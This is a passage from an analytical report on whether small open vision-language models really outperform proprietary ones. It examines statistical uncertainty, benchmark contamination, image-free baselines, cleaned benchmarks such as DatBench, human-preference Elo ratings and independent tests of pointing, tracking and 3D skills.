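Averaged over all 15 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about two points. Without mathematics, the 8B model leads by about one, because its lead in spatial reasoning outweighs its deficits of 5.2 points on general questions and 3.9 on charts. A developer could defend either average, since there is no natural rule for how many of the benchmarks should test mathematics. Hu and colleagues report the categories in separate columns instead of combining them this way, so readers can see the pattern.

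The same reversal can happen inside a category. OpenVLThinkerV2 averages 53.9 on RefSpatial and RoboSpatial, and RoboRefer, an open model trained specially for spatial tasks, averages 53.4, but RoboRefer wins by 3.8 points on RefSpatial alone. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that loss and call it marginal. They also describe OpenVLThinkerV2 as "on par" with another specialist, SpatialRGPT, on RoboSpatial, where OpenVLThinkerV2 scores 63.2 and SpatialRGPT scores 66.7. That may be fair, but by the same standard, a 0.9-point lead over GPT-4o should also count as a tie.

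### Choosing what to report

Every benchmark a developer runs is another chance for a lucky result. ByteDance's *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* describes competitive performance across 106 datasets, and its abstract names two, MMMU and MathVista, as examples of its best reasoning results. If two equally good models took 106 independent tests, a given one would have about a 93% chance of winning at least one by a statistically significant margin, and would win between two and three that way on average. A paper that reported only those wins in its abstract would be accurate but misleading. Reporting every result avoids most of the problem, because readers can see how many tests were run.

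Statisticians correct for many comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each. Holm's method, which Chandrahas applied to all 36 pairs of the nine language models, multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good) by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After this correction, the same seven of the nine leads over GPT-4o above remain statistically significant. The weakest, on CharXiv, has a corrected p-value of 0.025.

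Choosing a model version by its test score is harder to detect. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good checkpoints during training, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of MMMU's questions. The highest-scoring one will beat its true accuracy by about 1.1 points on average, which is more than the lead over GPT-4o. There is no evidence that Hu and colleagues chose their checkpoint this way.

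Yang and Chen asked how many hidden attempts it would take to undermine a published lead. They cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform where people compare two models' answers, and released the best. Because variants of one model make similar mistakes, testing 27 of them inflates the top score only as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would. Yang and Chen also examined 394 claims that one model ranks above its neighbor on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of text models, and found that in 391 of them the lead was too small to support the claim even with no hidden attempts. The leaderboard lists many nearly identical models next to each other, so this result is weak evidence about larger gaps such as the one on MathVista.

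The DatologyAI Team (2026) argues in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* that improvements of a few percent on vision-language benchmarks more plausibly come from fitting a benchmark's quirks than from real ability. The team was introducing its own cleaned-up set of benchmarks, and it offers this as a judgment without measuring it. Sampling-error formulas cannot detect such fitting, because a larger sample from the same benchmark would show the same gain.

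### How often papers report uncertainty

There seems to be no count of how many vision-language papers report intervals. The closest is a review by Bean and colleagues of benchmarks for language models, including some with images, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of another area of AI research, found that of 27 papers that evaluated a model, 12 gave no intervals or tests for their main results, and at least seven changed a design, metric or threshold after seeing results.

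Reported confidence intervals may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. In medical imaging, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) concludes that common sample sizes often can't support the claim that a new method outperforms an old one.

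Vision-language papers differ in whether they report sampling error. Hu and colleagues and the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* print single scores in their results tables. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark about mirrors and depth, states that it reports accuracies without error bars or tests. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding, prints intervals. GPT-5.4 scores 61.0 (57.1 to 64.9) and Cosmos3-Nano scores 60.2 (56.5 to 63.9). These intervals overlap heavily, so the 0.8-point gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is better overall. By category, Cosmos3-Nano is slightly ahead on perception and understanding, and GPT-5.4's clearest advantage is 6.6 points on interaction. The paper notes that its intervals don't account for randomness in the models' answers or for changes a provider makes to its model.

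## Training on the tested material and answering without the image

OpenVLThinkerV2's lead over GPT-4o on MathVista is too large to be luck, but it would be poor evidence of skill at solving math problems with figures if the model's training data included the questions, or if a model could answer many of them from the text alone. Either problem can affect any model in the table, including the proprietary ones.

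### Three ways to train on a test

The simplest case is contamination in the strict sense, where a benchmark's own questions are in the training data and the model can recall the answers.

A training set can also come from the same source as the benchmark. Many benchmarks have an official training split that their creators built from the same kinds of charts, documents or geometry problems as the test, often with the same question templates. Training on this split is allowed, but it gives a model practice on the kind of material it will be tested on.

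Developers can also train a model to give answers in the form that a benchmark rewards. Ye and colleagues exposed this practice by rewording prompts.

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) measured the first two effects on one open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 61.4 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Adding 1,340 of the test questions to its training data raised the score by about nine points, to between 69.4 and 71.5 depending on where in the data the questions sat. Adding 2,000 questions from the official training split instead raised it by about three points, to 64.3.

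How well outsiders can check whether a model trained on benchmark questions depends on what its developer publishes. If the training data are public, as with Ai2's Molmo models, anyone can search them for the questions. If only the weights are public, researchers have to look for signs of memorization in the model's behavior, including the probability it gives to each word. For a proprietary model, they usually have only its answers. GPT-4o may also have trained on MMMU or MathVista, but nobody outside OpenAI can search its training data.

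Hu and colleagues trained OpenVLThinkerV2 with three days of reinforcement learning on a filtered part of OneThinker-600k, but the main text of their paper describes no check for benchmark questions in that set. Alibaba's training data for the base model are private. If the base model had been trained on MMMU questions, its score and OpenVLThinkerV2's would both be too high. The measured gain from reinforcement learning would still be roughly right, but the lead over GPT-4o would be inflated unless GPT-4o had also been trained on the questions.

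### How much overlap researchers have found

Estimates run from a fifth of one percent to 84%, mainly because researchers count different things.

The highest contamination figure comes from *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024), which compared the images in SEED-Bench, MMBench and MME with three large public collections of captioned pictures. It counted a benchmark image as contaminated if a widely used image-comparison model scored its similarity to a training image above 0.9. In the worst pairing of benchmark and collection, 84.46% of the benchmark's images were contaminated by this measure. When the text had to match too, the worst figure was 33.13%. The image-only count is weak evidence of cheating, because a similar picture with an unrelated caption doesn't reveal the answer.

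*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the DatologyAI Team, applies a much stricter rule to about ten million training documents. It removes a document only if the image is nearly identical to a benchmark image and the text contains at least 80% of the four-word sequences in a benchmark question and its answer. The team adjusts these thresholds for some benchmarks. Both conditions are needed because datasets often reuse a picture with a different question, which is ordinary training material, and because a standard question like "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated charts.

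The rule flagged 0.19% of the documents as matching one or more of 62 benchmarks. MathVista, whose usual split has 1,000 questions, matched 0.064% of the documents, or roughly 6,400. Only VQA-v2, an older set of questions about photographs, matched more. MathVista shares image sources with common training sets, so it is one of the likelier benchmarks to leak into an open model's training data, but this doesn't show that OpenVLThinkerV2 saw any of it. The team acknowledges that the filter can't find what the language model memorized before it was connected to a vision encoder.

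In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) compared the images of 66 benchmarks with those in four open training sets. Between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in three widely used sets also appeared in the benchmarks, compared with 1.02% in their own set, FineVision. They then removed the matching images, retrained a small model on each cleaned set and tested it on eleven benchmarks, including MMMU, ChartQA and DocVQA. The average score fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the other three sets.

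Those drops are larger than OpenVLThinkerV2's leads over GPT-4o on MMMU (0.9) and ChartQA (0.7), but they come from a model with only 460 million parameters and may not apply to an 8B one. They probably also overstate memorization, because removing an image removes every question about it, including ones that aren't in any benchmark.

*LMMs-Eval* (2024) found that more than 20% of ChartQA, VQA-v2 and two other datasets overlapped with LLaVA's training data, and confirmed that this was because LLaVA's developers had included those datasets' training splits.

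### Testing for memory from outside

Researchers who don't have a model's training data can test for memorization by changing a question in a way that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score falls. Song and colleagues moved the correct option to a different letter, which should lower the score of a model that has memorized "the answer is B". The table shows the change in score, in points, for some of the models they tested.

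| Model | ScienceQA, training split | ScienceQA, test split | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.1 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | −0.3 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Yi-VL-6B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +5.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 |

Song and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more contaminated than open ones. On these multiple-choice tests, the evidence for that comes almost entirely from Claude. Its score fell 5.3 points on the training split, which is more than four standard errors, and 2.4 points on the test split, which could be chance. GPT-4o showed no sign of memorization on these tests, although it lost 3.7 points on a separate test of filling in missing words in photo captions.

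Some of the score changes can't come from memorization. Yi-VL-6B gained 5.2 points on MMStar when the answer options changed position, presumably because it picks certain letters more often, and the same bias could lower another model's score.

The method also misses much of the contamination. The LLaVA models trained on the ScienceQA test questions still scored 66.9 to 68.1 with the options shuffled, about six points above the clean model. Two-thirds of the inflation remained because the models had learned the answers as well as the letters. Clean results for GPT-4o and the open models are therefore weak evidence that they were not trained on these questions.

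*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) goes further by altering the pictures. With 440 hand-checked images, it identified LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B models that had been deliberately trained on test questions, under each of four training strategies. Contamination is harder to detect in models that weren't deliberately contaminated. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) ran a statistical test on twelve model-benchmark pairs and got two positive results. Further checks traced a signal on PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope slides, to the order of the benchmark's questions, and cast doubt on an apparent text match for Qwen2.5-VL.

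Newly written questions avoid much of this difficulty, as long as both models answer them soon after publication. But all 18 benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used were public before they trained OpenVLThinkerV2.

### Answering without the image

A blind baseline is the score a model gets when it is given the question without the picture. If a model scores 50 with the pictures and 35 without them, the pictures account for only 15 of the 50 points.

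Many benchmark questions can be answered without the image. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI paper that introduced a cleaned collection of benchmarks called DatBench, gives some examples. One asks how many stages a mosquito goes through as it develops, which is general knowledge. Another asks the color of a toilet. A third, from MathVision, asks how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30, and the answer, 13, can be worked out from the text alone. Tests with several images have the same weakness. *ASTERISM* (2026) removed a question about what a piece of code prints because the text shows that 200 is not greater than 333, so the code prints nothing.

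The systematic critique began in 2024 with *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, which introduced MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require the image. Song and colleagues gave these questions without images to six text-only language models, with an instruction to say when they didn't know the answer. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B. They took this as a sign that the text of the questions had leaked into the models' training data. LLaMA2-7B may instead have ignored the instruction and guessed, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

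A model tested without the images can still get some answers right by luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort tried every task three times without the images or video. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. One of its lucky answers was that a musician could not reach the conductor from his seat, which it had about a 50% chance of guessing. Almost none of the benchmark can therefore be reliably solved without the images or video, although counting every task passed at least once would have put the share at 13%.

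A blind test can also miss shortcuts. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) points out that a model may do badly without the images but later learn the benchmark's regularities, such as that the answer to a certain kind of counting question is usually 2. It proposes splitting the test set into parts, training a simple model on the text and answers of all parts but one, and measuring how well it predicts the answers in the remaining part. Accuracy above chance means that patterns in the text help predict the answers without the image. A model could learn such patterns from training data that share the benchmark's templates, even if the data contain no test questions.

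Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, classify individual questions in more detail. From many models' answers, they estimate the chance of a correct answer with the image alone (*p_v*), the text alone (*p_t*), both (*p_vt*) and neither (*p_0*). A question depends on the text to the extent that *p_t* exceeds the larger of *p_v* and *p_0*, and needs both if *p_vt* exceeds the larger of *p_v* and *p_t*. They combine these estimates with a separate analysis of the question's content, because an ordinary chart question can look impossible if the models are weak.

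### What a cleaned-up benchmark shows

The largest recent check is DatBench, from January 2026. The DatologyAI Team first tested 27 open models with one to ten billion parameters on 33 existing datasets without the images, and removed the questions that too many models got right. It then used GPT-5.2 to check whether the questions that every model got wrong with the image had a wrong reference answer, ambiguous wording or a picture that was too blurred.

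| Category | Removed as solvable without the image | Removed as mislabeled, ambiguous or blurred |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 72.1% | 1.0% |
| Charts | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| Mathematics and logic | 47.8% | 5.9% |
| Text in scenes | 43.3% | 2.7% |
| Counting | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Documents | 40.4% | 5.1% |
| Grounding | 27.7% | 0.9% |
| Spatial reasoning | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| Diagrams and tables | 16.4% | 4.9% |
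| All | 53.9% | 3.0% |

The first column overstates the problem. VQA-v2 supplies 97% of the general questions, so the 72% is weak evidence about MMMU or MMBench. In VQA-v2 and other open-answer sets, a question is removed if any of the 27 models answers it correctly without the image, so hardly any yes-or-no questions would remain.

Multiple-choice tests such as MMBench and MathVision have a higher threshold of six models, but even that is low. If 27 models picked at random among four options, seven or more would be right on 53% of the questions. The paper is also inconsistent about charts. Its appendix describes tests like ChartQA as having almost no questions that models can solve without the image, but by its own count it removes 48% of their questions.

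The drop in average score when the image is removed is more useful. It is 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for grounding, but only 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. Since most of these models score between about 20 and 50 on the original mathematics questions, a good part of that score comes from the text. OpenVLThinkerV2's large mathematics leads over GPT-4o may well mean that it solves written problems better, but they may show little about which model reads figures better. Testing both models without images would separate these abilities, but Hu and colleagues report no such scores.

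Wrong labels matter less for the running example. The check removed 7.2% of MathVision, 4.8% of MathVista, 4.2% of AI2D, 1.4% of ChartQA and 2 of DocVQA's 5,349 questions. Among the well-known benchmarks, MMMU-Pro lost the most, at 24.3%. These figures could be too high because GPT-5.2 had instructions to discard a question when in doubt. They could also be too low because it never saw questions that one or more models had "answered correctly", where the label may also be wrong. A wrong label hurts a model that reads the image properly, so it tends to shrink a stronger model's lead. On MathVista, though, 48 bad questions are far too few to produce a gap of 157.

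### Removing the options

The DatologyAI Team also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and had a language model judge the replies. On AI2D, the average score of the 27 models fell from 77.6 to 40.5, and the model with the best multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points. Some of the drop occurs because models can no longer guess or eliminate options. Some probably comes from questions that are vague without their options, which is why the team left MMBench in its original form.

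Whether OpenVLThinkerV2's 2.6-point lead over GPT-4o on AI2D would survive without the options is unknown, because the team tested no proprietary models.

The team's own scores show that its cleaned benchmark preserves the order of broad tiers of models but not of models that rank close together, although the team says it preserves the ranking. The table gives some results for the general category, which combines VQA-v2, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. "Cleaned" means after the removals above, and "selected" is a smaller set of questions that best separate strong models from weak ones.

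| Model | Original | Cleaned | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 78.9 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 78.8 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 77.6 | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| InternVL3-9B | 75.3 | 54.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 75.0 | 54.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 62.1 | 56.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B goes from last of these seven models to first when faulty questions and those that can be answered without the image are removed. Its original score, eight points below its 3B sibling's, looks odd and may reflect answer format more than ability. The gap between Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-3B also widens, from 0.3 points on the original tests to 10.5 on the selected questions. Much of the original average evidently measured something a 3B model could do as well as an 8B one.

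*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* notes that even a random sample of questions keeps the overall ranking when the models range from weak to strong. A preserved ranking therefore gives little assurance when comparing two models a few points apart.

### When the comparator wrote the training data

Some open models were trained partly on the output of the proprietary models they are now compared with. Wiedmann and colleagues list several training sets that contain such output. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 158,000 examples in LLaVA's first instruction set. For ShareGPT4V, GPT-4V described 100,000 images, and a captioning model then extended the set to 1.2 million. ShareGPT-4o consists of annotations by GPT-4o, which also wrote material for the open video sets LLaVA-Video and VideoEspresso.

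A student model trained on GPT-4o's answers can still outscore GPT-4o on a benchmark. Suppose GPT-4o answers 100 training questions and gets 70 right. If the developers keep only the answers that match a known reference, the student trains on 70 correct solutions and none of the 30 mistakes. It can also learn from human-labeled data, and it can train only on charts, while GPT-4o has to handle many kinds of tasks. If the developers keep the mistakes as well, the student will tend to copy them, and any lead over GPT-4o has to come from its other data.

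Outperforming the teacher this way shows that a small model can learn GPT-4o's skill at one kind of task, with some improvement from filtering and practice. It doesn't show that the small model could have reached this level without GPT-4o, or that it has caught up on tasks the training set left out. These limits apply less directly to OpenVLThinkerV2's reinforcement learning, which gave the model no teacher's answers to copy.

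### When practice is real skill

Developers can reasonably defend much of this training. It makes a model better at reading charts, for example, and a user with charts to read doesn't care whether the skill came from a dataset that resembles ChartQA.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* offers some evidence that training aimed at particular benchmarks also improves scores on others. The DatologyAI Team trained two 2B models for the same number of tokens, one on an ordinary open mixture and the other on a mixture it had filtered, rebalanced and extended with synthetic examples. Before training, it removed matches to the benchmarks from both mixtures. The second model averaged 15.4 points higher than the first on eleven benchmarks that had influenced which examples the team made or chose, including DocVQA, ChartQA and MathVista. It averaged 7.2 points higher on nine benchmarks that had played no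 part in those decisions.

The average gain is about twice as large on the eleven familiar benchmarks as on the nine unfamiliar ones, but only because the eleven include four grounding benchmarks, on which the ordinary mixture did very badly. Without those four, the average gain is 4.8, smaller than on the unfamiliar benchmarks. One of the nine tests brand identification in product photos, which the team hadn't prepared for, and the score rose from 31.5 to 36.7. All nine scores improved, though the models were small and DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation.

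OpenVLThinkerV2's results are consistent with the idea that skill gained in training carries over to other tasks, but not very far. By Hu and colleagues' category averages, it gained 7.0 points over the base model in mathematics, 6.6 on general questions and 6.1 on charts, but only 2.7 in spatial reasoning, which they describe as outside the training distribution. On the RefSpatial pointing test, it gained at most 0.7 points. These gains are approximate because the base scores are uncertain. A robotics team that needs a model to point at things should therefore give little weight to the mathematics scores. A firm that reads scanned invoices can reasonably expect a high DocVQA score to carry over, and can check with a few hundred of its own invoices.

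## Human preference, independent tests and specialist skills

Human votes, in which a person reads two models' answers to a newly written question and picks the better one, avoid two of the main problems with benchmark scores. The result hardly depends on whether a model wrote "42" or "42%", and neither model can have trained on the question. However, voters have biases that a marking program doesn't.

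### What people prefer

In *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues reported what they called the biggest human-preference study of such models to date. They gave 27 models 15,000 pairs of an image and a prompt, and about 870 people made more than 325,000 comparisons between two models' answers. From these, they calculated an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each model. If models A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, A should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)) of their comparisons. Equal ratings mean 50%, and a 23-point lead means 53%.

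| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.5 | 1079 | 1 |
| Molmo-72B | 81.2 | 1077 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7 | 1069 | 4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 77.3 | 1056 | 6 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 74.6 | 1051 | 9 |
| GPT-4V | 71.1 | 1041 | 10 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.4 | 1037 | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.7 | 1025 | 14 |

GPT-4o leads Molmo-7B-D, the better of the two 7B models, by 23 points. Each pair of models received about 450 ratings, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±9 points on the gap between two models if the ratings are independent. GPT-4o's lead over Molmo-7B-D exceeds that margin, but its two-point lead over Molmo-72B does not.

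Small Elo gaps can understate how strongly people prefer one model, because many comparisons end in a tie. In the expanded version of *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a 33-point lead over Molmo-7B-D, which implies that it wins 55% of the time. Excluding ties, Claude won 65% of comparisons.

The table also shows that voters and benchmarks can rank models differently. Qwen2-VL-72B beats GPT-4o on the benchmark average but ranks below GPT-4V with voters. An Ai2 experiment suggests why. Ai2 trained a version of Molmo-7B-D whose second training stage used only academic question sets, such as ChartQA and DocVQA. Its benchmark average was modestly lower than the standard model's (72.5 against 76.9), but it won only 17% of their untied comparisons. Academic answers are very short, and people dislike the replies of a model fine-tuned only on them. The standard Molmo avoids this with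 style tags. Ai2 puts a tag such as "vqa2:" before a benchmark question to get a terse answer, and leaves it out when people are voting.

Results differ again on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. In November 2024, Molmo-72B ranked above every other open model in the site's English-language vision ranking, but below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ai2 thinks the questions explain the difference, since its own set included many on counting and image description, which Molmo is good at.

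Visitors to a public ranking site choose the questions, often can't check a difficult answer, and may prefer one that is longer or better formatted. Companies can also test many versions privately and publish the best result, as Meta did with Llama 4. The ranking is still useful because the model's developer doesn't choose the questions.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* describes a test in which GPT-4o, rather than human voters, compared answers to real user prompts in Chinese and English, under a protocol meant to control for style. MiMo-VL-7B ranked first among open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The ranking reflects GPT-4o's preferences on prompts Xiaomi chose, although the report calls it a good proxy for user preference.

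### Molmo 2 and its voters

Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, repeated the exercise for video with 21 models. They kept 450 of the questions annotators wrote, most of them open-ended, and added 51 requests for a description of a video. They collected 501 ratings for each pair of models, evidently one per prompt.

| Model | Overall | Questions | Descriptions | Average of video benchmarks |
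|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1096 | 1090 | 1148 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1082 | 1076 | 1126 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1076 | 1075 | 1086 | 65.0 |
| Molmo 2 8B | 1057 | 1059 | 1049 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1054 | 1048 | 1105 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | 1031 | 1019 | 1136 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1008 | 1008 | 1009 | 59.6 |

Ai2 says proprietary systems "still lead overall", but Molmo 2 8B ranks fifth, behind three Gemini models and GPT-5 mini and ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 26-point lead over GPT-5 means it should win about 54% of their comparisons. Clark and colleagues plot confidence intervals from 1,000 resampled rounds. A rough calculation from the number of ratings gives a margin of error of about ±9 points for the gap between two models, but the true margin is probably wider because every rating comes from the same 501 prompts.

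Molmo 2's lead over GPT-5 is therefore probably real for these prompts, but it may not reflect greater ability. GPT-5 also scored 45 points below the smaller GPT-5 mini. It was near the top for descriptions and did poorly only on questions, which made up 90% of the prompts. The annotators' comments suggest that Molmo 2 did well on questions because it explained its answers when the question called for it and was brief otherwise. Length and tone may therefore account for much of GPT-5's low rank.

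Molmo 2's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B is not statistically significant. Molmo 2 won 53% of their 501 direct comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 57%.

### Pointing, tracking and reading

The best evidence that small open models surpass proprietary ones comes from tests of narrow skills. Clark and colleagues tested Molmo 2 8B on pointing to, tracking, and counting objects in video. The table also includes document reading.

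| Skill and test | Who made the test | Molmo 2 8B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, ReasonVOS | Outside researchers | 65.8 | 52.6 | 24.7 |
| Tracking, MeViS | Outside researchers | 62.3 | 42.5 | 23.4 |
| Tracking, Molmo2-Track | Ai2 | 56.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pointing in video | Ai2 | 38.4 | 20.0 | 4.1 |
| Counting in video, BURST-VC | Ai2, from an outside dataset | 60.8 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
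| Counting in video, Molmo2-VC | Ai2 | 35.5 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| Counting in photographs, PixMo-Count | Ai2 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 67.2 |
| Reading documents, DocVQA | Outside researchers | 93.2 | 87.1 | 88.9 |

The tracking scores average two measures of how well the model's outline of an object matches the true one. Molmo 2 marks the object with points, and a separate program, Meta's SAM 2, turns the points into outlines. The proprietary models couldn't place points accurately, so the team asked them for boxes and used the boxes' centers as the points.

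Molmo 2 also leads in tracking on tests that Ai2 didn't create. It beats Gemini 3 Pro by about 20 points on MeViS, although its training data included MeViS examples, and by 13 points on ReasonVOS, which isn't among the training sets the team lists. On Ai2's own Molmo2-Track, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 47.9, higher than Gemini 3 Pro, so Molmo 2 leads the best proprietary model by 8 points.

The pointing result is harder to interpret. Clark and colleagues tuned the prompts for the other models, read the developers' guides and tried both points and boxes, but found no wording that worked well. Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, scored 0.0 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.5. A model that scores zero has probably never learned to give a time and position in video. That failure matters to someone who needs pointing, but the score is weak evidence of how well the model sees. The test also has only 181 examples.

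Results are closer on still images. On Point-Bench, an independent test with a public leaderboard, people score 89.1 and Molmo 2 8B scores 68.7. That puts the model ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 62.8, but only 1.6 points ahead of Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The team first published higher scores for Molmo 2, then corrected them after finding a bug in its evaluation.

Open models lead most consistently in document reading. In the comparison by Clark and colleagues, all eight open models with eight or nine billion parameters beat every proprietary model on DocVQA. Their scores run from 92.3 for InternVL3.5-8B to 96.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the best proprietary score is 91.7, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight models come from different developers, so the lead does not depend on a single model. But on InfoVQA, which has questions about infographics, Gemini 3 Pro beats all eight.

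The small models may already have lost their lead on documents, since nearly all of GPT-5.4's DocVQA answers were acceptable in the independent audit by Ye and colleagues. In the same audit, though, InternVL3-8B kept most of its lead over GPT-5.4 on ST-VQA, which tests reading text in everyday photographs.

Ai2 (2026) also reported in an April newsletter that its agent MolmoWeb, which operates websites from screenshots, beat agents built on GPT-4o, and beat OpenAI's own computer-use agent on three of four benchmarks. With four parallel attempts, MolmoWeb passed the best single-attempt results on two benchmarks, including those of agents powered by GPT-5. The second comparison is uneven because the GPT-5 agents would have gained from extra attempts too. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in four independent attempts about 94% of the time.

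### Molmo 3 against GPT-6 Astra

Molmo 3 8B has the widest leads so far. According to 智东西, it beats GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 13 skills and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model about three times its size, on all 13. The skills involve three-dimensional space, such as judging how far away a point is, which way a surface faces, and where the same point appears in a second photograph. In one of Ai2's demonstrations, the model estimates that three cats in a room are 3.2, 3.5 and 5.7 meters from the camera. The order fits the picture, but the demonstration doesn't include measured distances to check the estimates against.

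Faisal (2026), in *Ai2 Releases Molmo 3, an Open AI Model That Sees in 3D*, and 智东西 give some of the scores:

| Test | Molmo 3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-Eval (depth of points, 17 datasets) | 83.0 (8B), 83.6 (4B) | Gemini 4 Argon 62.0; MoGe-2 63.9; DepthLM 52.4 |
| Surface direction | 66.6 (8B) | GPT-6 Astra 12.3 |
| Distance-Eval (distance between two points) | 77.3 (4B) | Qwen3.8-27B 36.3 |
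| SACo/Gold (outlining objects) | 84.0 (8B), 82.8 (4B) | SAM 3 92.2 |

Molmo 3 8B leads the specialist depth models MoGe-2 and DepthLM by about 19 and 31 points, which is more impressive than its lead over a general-purpose chatbot. Meta's SAM 3, which specializes in outlining objects, is still clearly better than Molmo 3 8B at that task.

Ai2 built Depth-Eval and other benchmarks for the release, along with 11 new training datasets covering the same kinds of task. Unlike Astra, Molmo 3 was trained on questions that Ai2 had defined, in the format that Ai2 then tested. This doesn't mean the test answers leaked.

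Astra's score of 12.3 for surface direction is so low that it may reflect a mismatch of conventions. Models have to give directions as numbers, and one that measures "toward the camera" where the test expects "away from the camera" will get nearly every answer wrong even if it sees the surface correctly. Neither 智东西 nor Faisal reports how Ai2 prompted Astra or what reasoning effort it used, and neither article's text names the two skills that Astra won.

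The two skills that Astra won could well be pointing in ordinary images and answering questions about space, but this is a guess based on Ai2's wording. In the sentences that らぼまる quotes, Ai2 claims a lead only over open-weight models in those two skills. It claims a lead over closed models in depth and surface direction, and over all the vision-language models it tested in finding a point across several views.

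The skill itself is probably real, because depth and surface direction have measurable answers and nobody has to judge the wording. The training experiments also show that the skill comes from reliable labels. For the 4B model's first training stage, Ai2 checked the labels against several measurements and kept the reliable ones, which raised the score for surface direction by 7.1 points over a mixture that included poor labels. For a dataset on handling objects, 552 people marked about 141,000 places to hold or move something. A model trained on their labels scored 74.0 for the direction of the movement, against 50.5 for one trained on labels written by a model.

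This suggests that a small model can beat a far more expensive one on tasks where good training data was scarce until somebody collected it. It also suggests the lead could disappear quickly, because OpenAI or Google could collect such data too, or use Ai2's.

### Tests by outsiders

*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent test of how well these models locate objects. It tested 12 proprietary and five open-weight models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemma families on photographs of 225 household and industrial objects. Given a request such as "the biggest mug", a model had to draw a box around the object in the picture and, in a second task, a 3D box around it.

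Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on both the 2D and 3D tests. It scored 72.6% in 2D but 12.4% in 3D, even though the 3D test accepted looser matches. The models usually centered their boxes on the right object but misjudged its distance by more than the object's size.

Hodan and colleagues also give a reason to discount OpenVLThinkerV2's lead on RefCOCO, the older test of locating objects. The strongest models reach about 90% on it, and other researchers have found labeling error rates of up to 24% in that family of tests. OpenVLThinkerV2 scores 90.7%, so part of its score may come from matching the labelers' habits.

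BOP-Refer isn't entirely neutral. One of its developers works at Google, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests, although people checked each one by hand. It came out before Molmo 3. It would be a good test of Ai2's claim that judging distance is what Molmo 3 does best, because its three-dimensional task depends on that skill and its organizers keep the answers to 1,400 test questions private.

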